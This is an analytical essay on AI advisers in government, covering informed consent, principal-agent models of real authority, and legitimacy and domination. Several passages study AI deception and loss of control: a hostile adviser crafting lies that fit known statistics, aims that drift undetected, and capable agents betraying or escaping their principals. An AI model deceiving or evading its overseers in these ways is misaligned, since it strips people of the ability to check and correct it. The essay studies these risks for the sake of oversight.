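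Suppose the woman lets the adviser manage her treatment for ten years. She can stop at any time, but she can't tell whether it is still doing well, and her doctors have forgotten how they would have treated her. By Millum and Bromwich's test, her consent is still valid as long as she knows what she is permitting and how to withdraw. That seems right if she foresaw this situation when she agreed. Someone who hires a guide to cross a desert has still consented to be guided even after she loses track of where she is. But if the woman agreed because she expected to notice when things went wrong, she has lost the safeguard her agreement depended on, and the hospital ought to tell her.

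She can withdraw her consent without good judgement, because refusing requires so little understanding, but she needs an occasion to consider it. Her consent could expire every year unless she renewed it. It could also lapse after events she can see for herself, such as an unexpected hospital stay. It should lapse if the developer replaces the model, because she agreed to rely on a system with a particular record, which the new one doesn't have yet.

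Withdrawing consent also has to work. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when one AI agent passes work to others, a user's decision to withdraw consent may not reach all of them. Some may carry on as if she still agreed, and other organisations may already have stored her data.

### From patients to peoples

If the woman refuses the operation, she keeps her liver and her neighbours are unaffected. But if she refuses to leave the valley, the government may send the police to remove her. Collective decisions bind people who reject them, and it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. If resettlement required the consent of all 1,500 adults in the valley, and each independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 22%. A single refusal would also affect other people. Doing nothing would leave the families who wanted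 the whole village to move exposed to the danger, and raising the dam would take money from taxpayers who may object.

Governments don't usually seek everyone's consent, even when lives are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of traffic regulations, which can greatly change the number of accidents. It also considers the idea, common among followers of John Locke, that people tacitly consent to their government. Tacit consent wouldn't be enough for most medical studies, so if the same principle applies in both fields, it can't justify a government either. But politics may work on a different principle. Either way, a family that has lived in a place for generations has not thereby agreed to whatever a minister's AI adviser recommends.

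The minister can't give the missing consent. When she signs the order she takes responsibility for it, as a patient does when she authorises an operation, but the homes aren't hers. In medicine, other people normally consent for a patient only when the patient can't decide, and the valley's adults can. If the order is legitimate, that must be because of how the government made it and what its opponents can do to contest it.

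Some of the ethics of consent still applies. A ministry that hid a known weakness in the adviser's forecasts to win a vote would be controlling voters just as a dishonest researcher controls a volunteer. A law that lets officials follow the adviser could expire after a few years, like a patient's standing consent. The government could also first offer each family money to leave, so that part of the decision would rest on individual consent. But if the school and the shop closed once most families had gone, those who had refused would have little choice.

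### Whether opting in is real

Even when everyone has a choice, AI may have shaped it beforehand. Eugene Yu Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To opt is to take up as one's own a choice that will change one's life, can't be undone and closes off other lives. Ji argues that AI systems can make people and groups feel they are opting even as their ability to opt weakens. They may adopt a future the system has made attractive before they have had a chance to question it, which Ji calls conversion. Or they may drift into a future through small steps, without noticing they have committed themselves.

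Suppose an AI adviser predicts that the families in a valley will probably leave, so the ministry stops repairing the road. The bus company then cuts its service, and young couples buy houses elsewhere. Five years later the residents vote to go. They have capacity, they know the facts, nobody is threatening them, and most of them would rather leave. All five elements of informed consent could be present, even though the prediction helped create the conditions that made leaving attractive.

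Ji argues conceptually and doesn't measure how often this happens. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people think possible. Planners could also run down a valley long before AI. Ji thinks AI differs because it can turn these loose influences into a single path that looks settled and freely chosen. That is plausible where everyone relies on the same adviser, but much less so where people can still hear from a neighbour who disagrees with it.

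Ji proposes three remedies. AI systems should state what prediction cannot settle, such as what it would be like to live somewhere else. They should fit their advice to the circumstances of the people they advise, especially those whom a mistake would harm most. Institutions should keep alternatives open and help people return to them if the recommended choice fails. In the valley's case, the ministry could maintain the road until after the vote and leave the houses standing for some years so that families could come back.

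## Delegation, and how control passes to the better informed

The water minister could keep her legal right to decide about the valley and still lose control of what happens there, because learning enough to disagree with her adviser takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Economists study this as part of the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone relies on an agent whose interests differ from hers and who knows things she doesn't or does things she can't see. For example, a homeowner who pays a builder by the day can't easily tell whether a wall had to come down. She could agree on a fixed price or watch him more closely, but both options have drawbacks.

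Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, asked who really makes the decisions when authority is delegated. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and often approve whatever their divisions propose. The model was built for firms, but it also fits a minister and her adviser.

### Why an uninformed principal signs

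Suppose the minister can carry out one of several flood schemes, or none. At first the schemes all look alike to her, and at least one is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Her best scheme is worth *B* to her. The adviser prefers the same scheme with probability *α*, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In the simplest version of the model, if the adviser prefers a different scheme, it is worth nothing to her, so the adviser's preferred scheme is worth *αB* to her on average.

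The minister chooses how hard to study the question. With probability *E* she learns what every scheme would do, and *g(E)* is what the effort costs her. The adviser learns the same facts with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

1. With probability *E*, she is informed. She picks her best scheme, worth *B*.
2. With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the adviser is informed. She approves its recommendation, worth *αB* on average.
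3. With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed. She does nothing and gets 0.

Her expected payoff is therefore:

*u* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g(E)*

In the second outcome she rubber-stamps the adviser's proposal. This is rational, because approving is worth *αB*, while doing nothing is worth 0 and choosing blindly is worth less than that. Even if *α* is only 0.1, so that the adviser usually prefers a different scheme from the one she would choose, she does best by approving. The adviser therefore has real authority, even though she keeps formal authority.

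This result depends on the adviser's preferred scheme never being worse for the minister than doing nothing. Suppose instead that *B* is 100 and that a scheme she would not have chosen leaves her 900 worse off. Approving is then worth 100*α* − 900(1 − *α*), which is positive only if *α* is above 0.9. Aghion and Tirole point out that a principal who faces harmful proposals can refuse to sign until the agent rules them out, provided she can verify what he tells her. A minister who can't check the advice has to rely on her estimate of *α* instead.

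### How much her own knowledge is worth

The minister gets *B* if she is informed, and still gets *eαB* on average by taking advice if she isn't. Her own knowledge is therefore worth only the difference, *B*(1 − *αe*). She should keep studying until this difference equals *g′(E)*, the marginal cost of effort.

Suppose *B* is 100 and the effort costs 50*E*². The marginal cost is 100*E*, so she should choose *E* = 1 − *αe*. These figures simplify the original model, in which the marginal cost rises without limit as she approaches certainty. They also hold *e* fixed, whereas in the original *e* depends on how much she interferes. The adviser's real authority is the chance that its recommendation determines the decision.

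| *α* | *e* | Chance she is informed (*E*) | Adviser's real authority | Her payoff | Her payoff if she never studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 54.5 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 68 | 60 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 95.1 | 95 |

The adviser is more capable in the second row than in the first, and better aligned with her in the third than in the second. At each step she studies less and is better off, and the adviser decides more without anyone having seized power or broken a rule. Studying the question herself adds 24.5 points to her payoff with the first adviser but only about 0.1 with the last, so a finance ministry looking for savings would have a good case for cutting her research staff.

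Heavy workloads and urgent decisions speed this up. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many subordinates loses control over each of them, and investigates less when a decision can't wait. When several owners share the benefits of a project, each also has less reason to study it. Voters are in a similar position, but there are far more of them. If a million voters shared the 100 points equally, being informed would be worth at most 0.00004 points to each, even with the adviser in the second row.

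In the original model, principals sometimes gain by giving up formal authority too. Human agents put less effort into learning about projects when they expect their superiors to overrule them, so a principal may encourage them by delegating the decision. An AI adviser that analyses every question it receives needs no such encouragement. *AI as Strategist*, which uses a different model, finds that AI needs less formal authority precisely where its analysis is superior. The minister might therefore keep her formal authority indefinitely, because nobody would gain much by taking it away.

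### If the adviser's aims drift

The figures so far assume that *α* stays constant and that the minister knows its value. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, call it unrealistic to assume that a principal knows an AI system's bias.

Suppose she has the best adviser in the table and studies 5% of cases successfully. Then an update lowers *α* from 0.95 to 0.8, and her average payoff falls from 95.1 to 80.9. If the results of her decisions take decades to appear, she can notice the change only by studying a case and disagreeing with the adviser. This will happen in 1% of cases, so there is a 37% chance that she will see no disagreement in her next 100 decisions. If she had studied 40% of cases successfully, she would almost certainly have seen several. But before the update, that much study would have lowered her average payoff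 by about six points, with no visible benefit.

She has a reason to choose more study than the simple model recommends, as insurance against drift. How much more depends on how likely the drift is and how bad it could be, and she can't infer either from the adviser's past performance.

### The wish to decide for oneself

The model gives the minister no payoff for making the decision herself, but many people care about doing so. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people would pay to stay in charge. Participants acting as principals could keep the right to choose a project or delegate it to an agent. Each principal named the lowest effort from the agent at which she would delegate. At that effort, keeping the right and delegating it were equally attractive to her, and each option amounted to a gamble with known odds and prizes. Later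 she put a value on both gambles, with no mention of delegation.

If principals had cared only about the gambles, they would have valued the two equally. On average they valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more, so they had been giving up money to keep control. This premium was larger when the stakes were higher and when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. People's wish to decide for themselves therefore may not fade as advisers become better aligned.

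*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two experiments on hiring and forecasting in which participants delegated too little to both an AI agent and a human one, even after learning that the agents performed better. They were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, which suggests that some of what looks like distrust of algorithms is a general wish to stay in charge.

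Adding this wish to the model slows the loss of control but does not prevent it. If the minister valued making an informed choice herself at an extra 17 points, she would successfully study 22% of cases with the best adviser, up from 5%, and the adviser would still settle the other 78%. People may also value holding a right more than doing the work needed to use it well.

### Knowledge that other people need

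The minister's rising payoff also doesn't count what other people lose when she stops learning. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an employer who has both a human agent and an AI system. As the AI becomes more reliable, the human may "fall asleep at the wheel" because his effort matters less often.

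In an extreme version, the employer and the human want the same thing, and with no AI the human always finds the best project. If an AI finds it half the time, the human puts in half the effort. At least one of them then finds it in only 75% of cases, so the employer would have been better off without the AI. A perfect AI would solve the problem, but an employer with an imperfect one may rationally prefer to make it less reliable. The voters are in this employer's position if the ministry's engineers stop studying the river because the adviser usually understands it better.

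The loss can also spread through a whole society. When people work something out, they learn about their own case and add a little to what everyone knows. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI gives people accurate advice about their own cases. They make better decisions now but put less effort into learning, so the shared knowledge that later decisions depend on shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough in response, shared knowledge eventually falls to zero. In the model, people may therefore be best off with advice of limited accuracy, while better ways of pooling what they learn always help.

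Acemoglu and colleagues find that some shared knowledge survives if AI can generate knowledge of its own. An adviser that far outthinks people could presumably generate a great deal, so a society that used it might keep making good decisions. But the knowledge would be the adviser's, and people would have even less knowledge of their own with which to judge the adviser.

### Whether smarter agents are worse agents

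Economists disagree with many AI safety researchers about whether a wider capability gap makes the principal-agent problem worse. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people gradually lose their influence over society. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano was describing agency failure, and that the large literature on the subject had not found smarter agents more problematic, all else equal. Models in that literature usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the principals' losses are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones. He thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who says AI is different.

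Critics reply that the literature almost never includes a principal who is less capable than her agent. In a typical model, both parties reason perfectly and the principal merely lacks some facts. Economists who rarely vary the gap in reasoning ability can't have shown that it is harmless. Hanson's claim also depends on all else being equal, and he lists conditions that do make agency harder, including information and actions that are hidden from the principal and from other agents, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. A superhuman adviser might well bring several of these conditions with it, so the minister could be in trouble even if Hanson is right about the effect of intelligence alone.

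In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong answers Hanson's example with real child monarchs. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III, and Edward was probably murdered. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that economists study settings where courts and rivals punish the worst betrayals. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on institutions that can enforce contracts against a very capable AI.

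These examples show that catastrophic failures happen, but not how often. One commenter objected that Armstrong had picked out the failures, and that he should have compared how often advisers deposed child rulers and adult ones. Another suggested that more capable agents might produce both bigger successes and more damaging failures. If so, Hanson could be right about the average ruler and Armstrong right to worry about the worst cases. The worst cases deserve the most attention when nobody can reverse the decision, as when handing over a country's government.

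People may also be unable to enforce limits on AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on systems that operate at superhuman speed and scale. But people have some means of control over software that child monarchs never had over regents. According to *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), the people who set the rules can control an AI agent's access to tools, communication channels and computing power, whereas Edward V could not stop Richard talking to the nobles. Such restrictions give people much more control over a system that acts than over one that only advises, because an adviser needs only the minister's attention.

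Formal models of AI agents have multiplied since 2025, but many leave out the minister's problem. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), the principal knows how the world works and the agent misunderstands it, the reverse of the minister's position. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) reviews models in which the principal can't see how much effort an AI puts in, or has to pay for audits. It adds that a contract gives an AI an incentive only if the AI's behaviour can respond to it, which economists can usually assume of people.

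### Trusting an adviser with some decisions

The best recent models that allow for uncertain alignment support limiting what an AI system may decide. Herrmann and colleagues show that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, because any difference in aims or beliefs will matter to some decision. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment. For example, people sensibly let financial advisers manage their savings, even though the advisers charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

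A more capable agent also has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, so it will face decisions that people have never faced. An adviser's good record on decisions the minister used to make is therefore limited evidence of how it would use powers she never had.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an AI that might be perfectly helpful or hostile. Suppose doctors know that 400 of 1,000 patients need a risky treatment, and they ask the AI whether some new attribute identifies them. The attribute splits the patients into groups of 400 and 600. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and the AI reports this. Given the same groups, a hostile AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 600 is 400, so the report matches the known total.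 The doctors would then treat the 600 patients who didn't need it and leave the other 400 untreated.

Checking the AI's advice against the overall statistics would not catch this lie. A better safeguard is to limit how many people the AI's information can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 1% of all patients, the AI can't plausibly claim that most of the other 99% need it, so it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients. The protection is weaker when about half the patients need treatment, because the AI could then mislead the doctors about the other 99% too.

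The ministry could use the same idea when offering grants to flood-proof houses, letting the adviser pick the 1% of households that most need help and using its older rules for the rest. But this limits only the number of decisions the adviser can affect, and a single decision about a dam may matter more than thousands of household grants.

Another approach is to extend an AI system's authority as evidence about it accumulates. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy that continuously adjusts this authority, whereas older theories of organisation fixed it in advance. This suits flood forecasts, which people can soon check against the river's actual level. It would offer little protection against an adviser that behaved well until it had enough authority to do serious damage.

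### What administrative law allows legislatures to delegate

Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, argues that American administrative law offers lessons for delegating to AI. Agencies understand their subjects better than the Congress that created them and the courts that review their decisions. They may also stray from their public purpose, for example when the industries they regulate capture them.

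Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. An instruction to reduce flood deaths at the lowest cost would give the water ministry's adviser such a principle, but an instruction to manage the river as it thinks best would not. Legislators should have to expressly authorise something as important as moving whole villages. Caputo suggests that humans might similarly have to design the rules for military use of autonomous AI, or at least closely direct any AI that designed them.

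Courts also decide how far an agency's powers extend. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws that give them their authority. Under the same principle, an AI adviser would not have the final say on what its instructions allow.

Procedure helps courts oversee decisions they can't judge on the merits. Agencies have to respond to public comments, consider all the evidence before them, and give their true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. A judge who knows nothing about hydraulics can still see whether an agency ignored the families' objections. In one of Caputo's examples, an AI proposes how dangerous a system must seem before its developer has to test it thoroughly, and an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal.

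This procedure depends partly on outsiders who understand the subject. A company's engineers or a university's hydrologists can tell the court where an agency's reasoning went wrong. They couldn't do that for AI advice that no human expert can follow, and a language model can easily produce a long record of plausible reasons. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems will reveal more of their true reasons than anyone can discover about an official's. Such tools might reveal the reasons without making them understandable to people. Limits on what an AI may decide are more reliable, because courts can enforce them without following its reasoning.

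### Limits that software can enforce

An AI agent may take thousands of actions a day, too many for a court or a minister to review. Some software developers therefore want to write the limits of its authority in a form that computers can apply. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) uses the term "delegation envelope" for the actions an agent may take without asking. Armesto and Kolb, who work for the software company Taller Technologies, offer the idea as a framework for research and present no experimental results.

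The main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin class stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It may use only the current travel policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, it can reserve a fare and draft a message to the traveller. If the price is close to the cap, it has to ask, and a foreign trip goes to someone with the authority to approve it. The system must be more certain of its authority before it takes more serious actions.

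The limits also have to cover combinations of actions. Armesto and Kolb note that a company may let the same person draft and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for one payment. A water ministry would need similar rules to stop an AI agent from gradually driving residents out of a valley through separate cuts to its roads, buses and schools. The ministry could forbid that combination once someone had thought of it, but a superhuman agent would probably find others that nobody had thought of.

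Such limits also do little about advice. As Park observes, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still have to sign. An envelope could stop the water minister's adviser from sending buses to collect the families, but the minister might send them herself because it told her to and she had no grounds to refuse. To limit this control, she would have to settle some questions before asking for its advice, and keep enough people who could help her do so.

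## Reasons citizens can follow and power they can take back

If the water minister empties the valley because her adviser told her to, the families can demand reasons they are able to assess and a way to overturn the order if those reasons turn out to be bad. They are entitled to both even if the order is right. Political philosophers have long discussed such demands as questions of legitimacy, but *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that critics who call automated decisions illegitimate have often ignored this work.

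### Public reason and open discussion

John Rawls gave the best-known account of the demand for reasons in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He held that because citizens of a free society disagree about religion and how to live, a government may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. On the most important questions, officials should rely on public reason, meaning arguments that citizens can assess whatever their religion or philosophy. The minister may say that a flood would probably kill 200 people, but not that God wants the valley empty. "The adviser recommends it" is harder to classify, because it favours no religion but lets citizens assess only the adviser's record, not the case for moving these particular families.

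Jürgen Habermas was more concerned with how laws come about, and thought a law is legitimate only if it can be traced to open discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler would fail both tests, because people couldn't follow its reasons and it would stand outside human discussion. An adviser would pass Habermas's test more easily, since parliaments often debate drafts that outsiders wrote, and the debate helps make the resulting law their own. But if members of parliament knew only that the adviser was usually right, they would have little to debate except whether to trust it.

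### Danaher's argument against rule by algorithm

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can contribute. Nobody has to hand over the right to decide, so the minister's ministry would count. His argument runs:

1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them.
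2. Increasing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He accepts the first premise because he thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that produced better evidence. If only procedures mattered, a respectful process could be legitimate even when everyone could see that it would end badly.

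Danaher argues that a government that coerces people should treat them as moral equals, so they must be able to scrutinise the factors the system relies on, though not every technical detail. A rough idea of the system, such as knowing only that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders, is not enough in his view.

He illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. Workers understand the purpose, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He expects public decisions to become similarly hard to follow as governments add complex systems to simple ones. Governments could insist on systems that people can interpret, but trade secrets, machine learning and the layering of programs on one another make this difficult. In the water minister's case, the second premise is true by assumption, since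 nobody can follow her adviser's reasoning.

The first premise is more doubtful, because existing governments don't fully meet the standard it sets. Few citizens could explain how their central bank sets interest rates. Danaher admits that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise that they should escape if they can. His argument is therefore best read as saying that the less people can understand a decision, the less legitimate it is, and that other benefits may or may not make up for the loss.

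### Resisting or accommodating it

Danaher doubts that people should refuse to be governed with algorithms. The technology is everywhere and easy to overlook, and refusing it would have moral drawbacks. An understaffed tax agency would miss evaders that an algorithm could find. Algorithms might also treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do, although programmers can build in their own biases.

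He is almost as doubtful about keeping the algorithms and giving people a role alongside them. People could review each decision, but not if its reasoning is impossible to interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens have to depend on them, which brings back the problem of rule by the wise. Drugs or implants might one day raise ordinary people to the experts' level, but even the cleverest human can't follow a process that sorts billions of pieces of data. Some activists want citizens to film and record the officials who watch them, which would show what the officials did but wouldn't explain an algorithm's reasons.

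Citizens could also have AI assistants of their own. Danaher objects that citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistants, and might not understand any more than before. In chess when he wrote, teams of people and computers played best when the people deferred to the computer, and a top player could hurt the team by second-guessing it. Merging human minds with computers might solve this, but the idea is speculative, and the merger might not leave the separate individuals whose participation Danaher wants to protect.

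He thinks the best hope is to combine two of these measures. The law would restrict governments to systems that human experts can review, and enhancement would bring other citizens closer to the experts. He doubts the enhancements will arrive in time. The legal limit could work without them, but the minister would then have to give up any advice that was better because it relied on reasoning nobody could follow.

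### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. For example, a minister who conceals her reasons may deprive the families of a fair appeal. But algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers don't apply to algorithms with quite the same force, and that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new arguments.

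This explains why opacity matters more in some decisions than in others. Hardly anyone is wronged if the ministry can't say why its adviser wanted sandbags delivered on Tuesday. But the families have a right to appeal against losing their homes, and they can't use that right effectively without knowing what to dispute.

But the conclusion about algorithmic rulers does little to excuse a minister who only takes advice. She still has the duties even if her adviser doesn't, and she may break them by acting on reasoning she can't pass on. The same is true of whoever chooses to install an algorithmic ruler. When a floodgate opens automatically, the officials who set the water level that triggers it still owe people an explanation.

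### What a government has to explain

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether those in power have the right to use it and are following proper procedures. He calls this the publicity requirement.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies them privately and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish he didn't drop. She can't prove that she is a constable, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give her any authority over him. Citizens also can't withdraw power unless they know who holds it and how they use it. Lazar therefore thinks governments owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person a decision affects. A man who deserved his punishment may have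 no complaint about it, but his fellow citizens can still object if the judge had no right to impose it.

The explanation needn't describe the inner workings of an AI model. Citizens should be able to learn:

- which rules the system applied, and on what evidence;
- whether it treated similar cases alike;
- whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result;
- who was responsible for each step, and who authorised them.

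In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people who had supposedly received too much in benefits. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged their incomes, which it should not have done. People could understand that fault without reading any code.

The water ministry could meet much of this standard. It could publish the question it asked, the evidence it supplied and the law that allowed it to consult the adviser. It could also run the question again with slightly different flood records. It would struggle to meet the further demand that citizens have some access to the reasons their representatives act on. Lazar compares a person who follows her horoscope in everything and happens to do well with someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The second person is more self-determining, and Lazar thinks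 the same is true of communities.

The comparison is a little unfair to the minister, because the adviser has a record of success and horoscopes do not. Voters can understand and endorse a policy of relying on a proven adviser, but they still would not know why the valley has to be emptied.

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works better even if no one can explain it. Lazar replies that doctors can test treatments in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust them. Governments often have neither advantage. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail will never learn what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, once the families have moved, a great flood could prove the danger was real, but nothing would show how they would have lived if they had stayed and no flood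 had come.

Explanations can also increase a government's power over people. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk considers explanations that tell people what would have changed a decision. Suppose a child protection algorithm tells parents that they can get their child back if they move house or have mental health treatment. They are free to refuse, but if they want their child back they effectively have no choice, so the state gains power over how they live through advice they can't question. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead, in terms the public can understand. The water ministry would have to explain how its resettlement policy distributes safety and loss, and defend that distribution by standards citizens had set through politics.

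### Whether a kind adviser can dominate

The parents' position is close to what Philip Pettit calls domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. Power is arbitrary in his sense if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. A slave is therefore unfree even if a kind master never gives an order. Laws also interfere with people, but they don't dominate citizens who can effectively contest them.

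Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to superintelligent AI and concludes that the "pets of kind owners are still pets". He argues that even an AI that listened to people and carried out only what they wanted would not be enough, because people must be able to stop a government whose reasons they reject, and a superintelligence could defeat their attempts. Even if the AI never wanted to harm people, they would depend on its goodwill as long as it could harm them.

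The minister's adviser has much less power than this. It can't send in the police, but it may still be able to interfere with people, because Pettit counts more than force as interference. In a passage that *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes, he says freedom requires "no doorkeeper who can close a door—or jam it, or conceal it". An adviser can conceal a door by leaving out the option of moving the whole village uphill. On Pettit's account, interference must also be a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so an honest omission wouldn't count. If the adviser has no intentions, it can't dominate anyone, but a developer who can secretly change its advice can still dominate people.

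Suppose, then, that the adviser has kind aims. The minister may always refuse its advice, but she never has grounds to. This alone doesn't put her in its power, since someone reading a sound proof has no grounds to reject it either, and mathematicians don't dominate their readers. But the reader could have caught a bad proof. To tell whether the minister could have caught bad advice, one can ask what she would have done if the adviser had recommended the opposite. If she would have raised the dam as readily as she emptied the valley, the outcome depends on the adviser's will and on nothing that she or the voters control. The adviser's kindness makes this power less dangerous but gives her no control over it.

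The minister, unlike a slave, can dismiss her adviser. If she could do that tomorrow and still run the ministry, it dominates her only slightly. If nobody else there could plan for a flood, or if voters would punish any minister who decided without it, her right to dismiss it gives her little protection. Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees, so an adviser could gradually come to dominate a government as the government found it harder to manage without the adviser. The families are worse off than the minister because they can't dismiss the adviser. Their freedom depends on her ability to refuse it and on their own power to challenge her.

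### Whether domination is always bad

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God would have even more uncontrolled power over people, but many people don't think they should want God not to exist. Luck also imagines that humanity becomes decadent and sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. A friendly AI that could stop this would be better than one that couldn't, even though it would dominate humanity. Parents have a similar power over their children, who are better off for it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them for the right reasons.

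This shows that domination can be worth accepting, not that a kind ruler avoids dominating people. The comparison with parents is also limited, because children grow up, whereas the capability gap between people and AI may keep widening. Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. People would have to find out whether it was before giving it a power they couldn't take back.

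Lazar rejects Pettit's standard for another reason. No society can remove every possibility of interference, so he would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. By that measure, a very reliable adviser might pose little threat to liberty, but it could still threaten the other two values he cares about, equality among citizens and their collective control of shared institutions.

### Rost's six tests

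Legitimacy and non-domination are two of the six dimensions on which Rost would judge any proposal to give an AI system a role in government. He first applies each one to an existing institution. He then imagines a single AI, far more capable than any person or institution, with binding authority over a limited subject. People can override it by law and must periodically renew its mandate. He assumes it at least tries to do its job.

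| Dimension | Question | Existing institution | What the AI's failure calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a defensible right to rule? | COMPAS in criminal sentencing | New theory |
| Accountability | Must it answer for what it does? | Central banks | Mainly technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Technical progress, perhaps |
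| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its decisions? | European Commission | New theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' scrutiny of EU laws | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Better institutions |

The central bank illustrates Rost's most original claim, that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all deteriorate together if an AI reasoned far beyond the people overseeing it. If the bank's published minutes are vague, a legislative committee can still ask its officials hard questions, and if the answers are poor, the committee can oppose the governor's reappointment. Each check can make up for a weakness in another, but all of them work only because legislators and their economists can judge how well the bank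 is doing. With an AI that reasoned far beyond them, they couldn't interpret its records or assess its testimony, and they wouldn't know when to punish it.

Suppose three checks each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all fail whenever the overseers can't understand what is going on, all three will miss it 20% of the time, or 25 times as often.

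Rost thinks two of the failures need new political theory. Nobody has worked out what it would mean to justify a decision to people who couldn't follow the reasoning, or for people to contest a ruler who outperforms them at everything. He suggests limiting such an AI to subjects where people can judge it by results.

### How far the tests reach

Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a capability gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate an AI well enough to keep the usual checks working, so the checks fail by definition. It remains unclear which decisions, if any, will involve a gap that wide. Rost also considers a related objection, that a ruler nobody understands was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. This shows that not everything fails them, but not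 that his imagined AI could ever have passed.

Some checks also need very little understanding. A law that authorises the adviser for three years will expire whether or not anyone can judge the adviser's work, and voters can see that a town has flooded. Rost accepts that sanctions are the most promising part of accountability, but doubts that they would work against an AI that could get around them. That worry is more serious if the AI rules than if it advises, because an adviser would have to talk people out of using the sanctions.

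People don't always have to be as intelligent as the decision-maker to contest a decision, either. A family could show that the ministry gave the adviser the wrong flood record for their street, or object that it never asked what would happen to the graveyard. Voters regularly remove governments without winning an argument about economics. So contestation may need less new theory than Rost thinks, provided that courts and elections can still change the outcome. Public justification is harder, because the families can vote in a working election and still not know why they should go.

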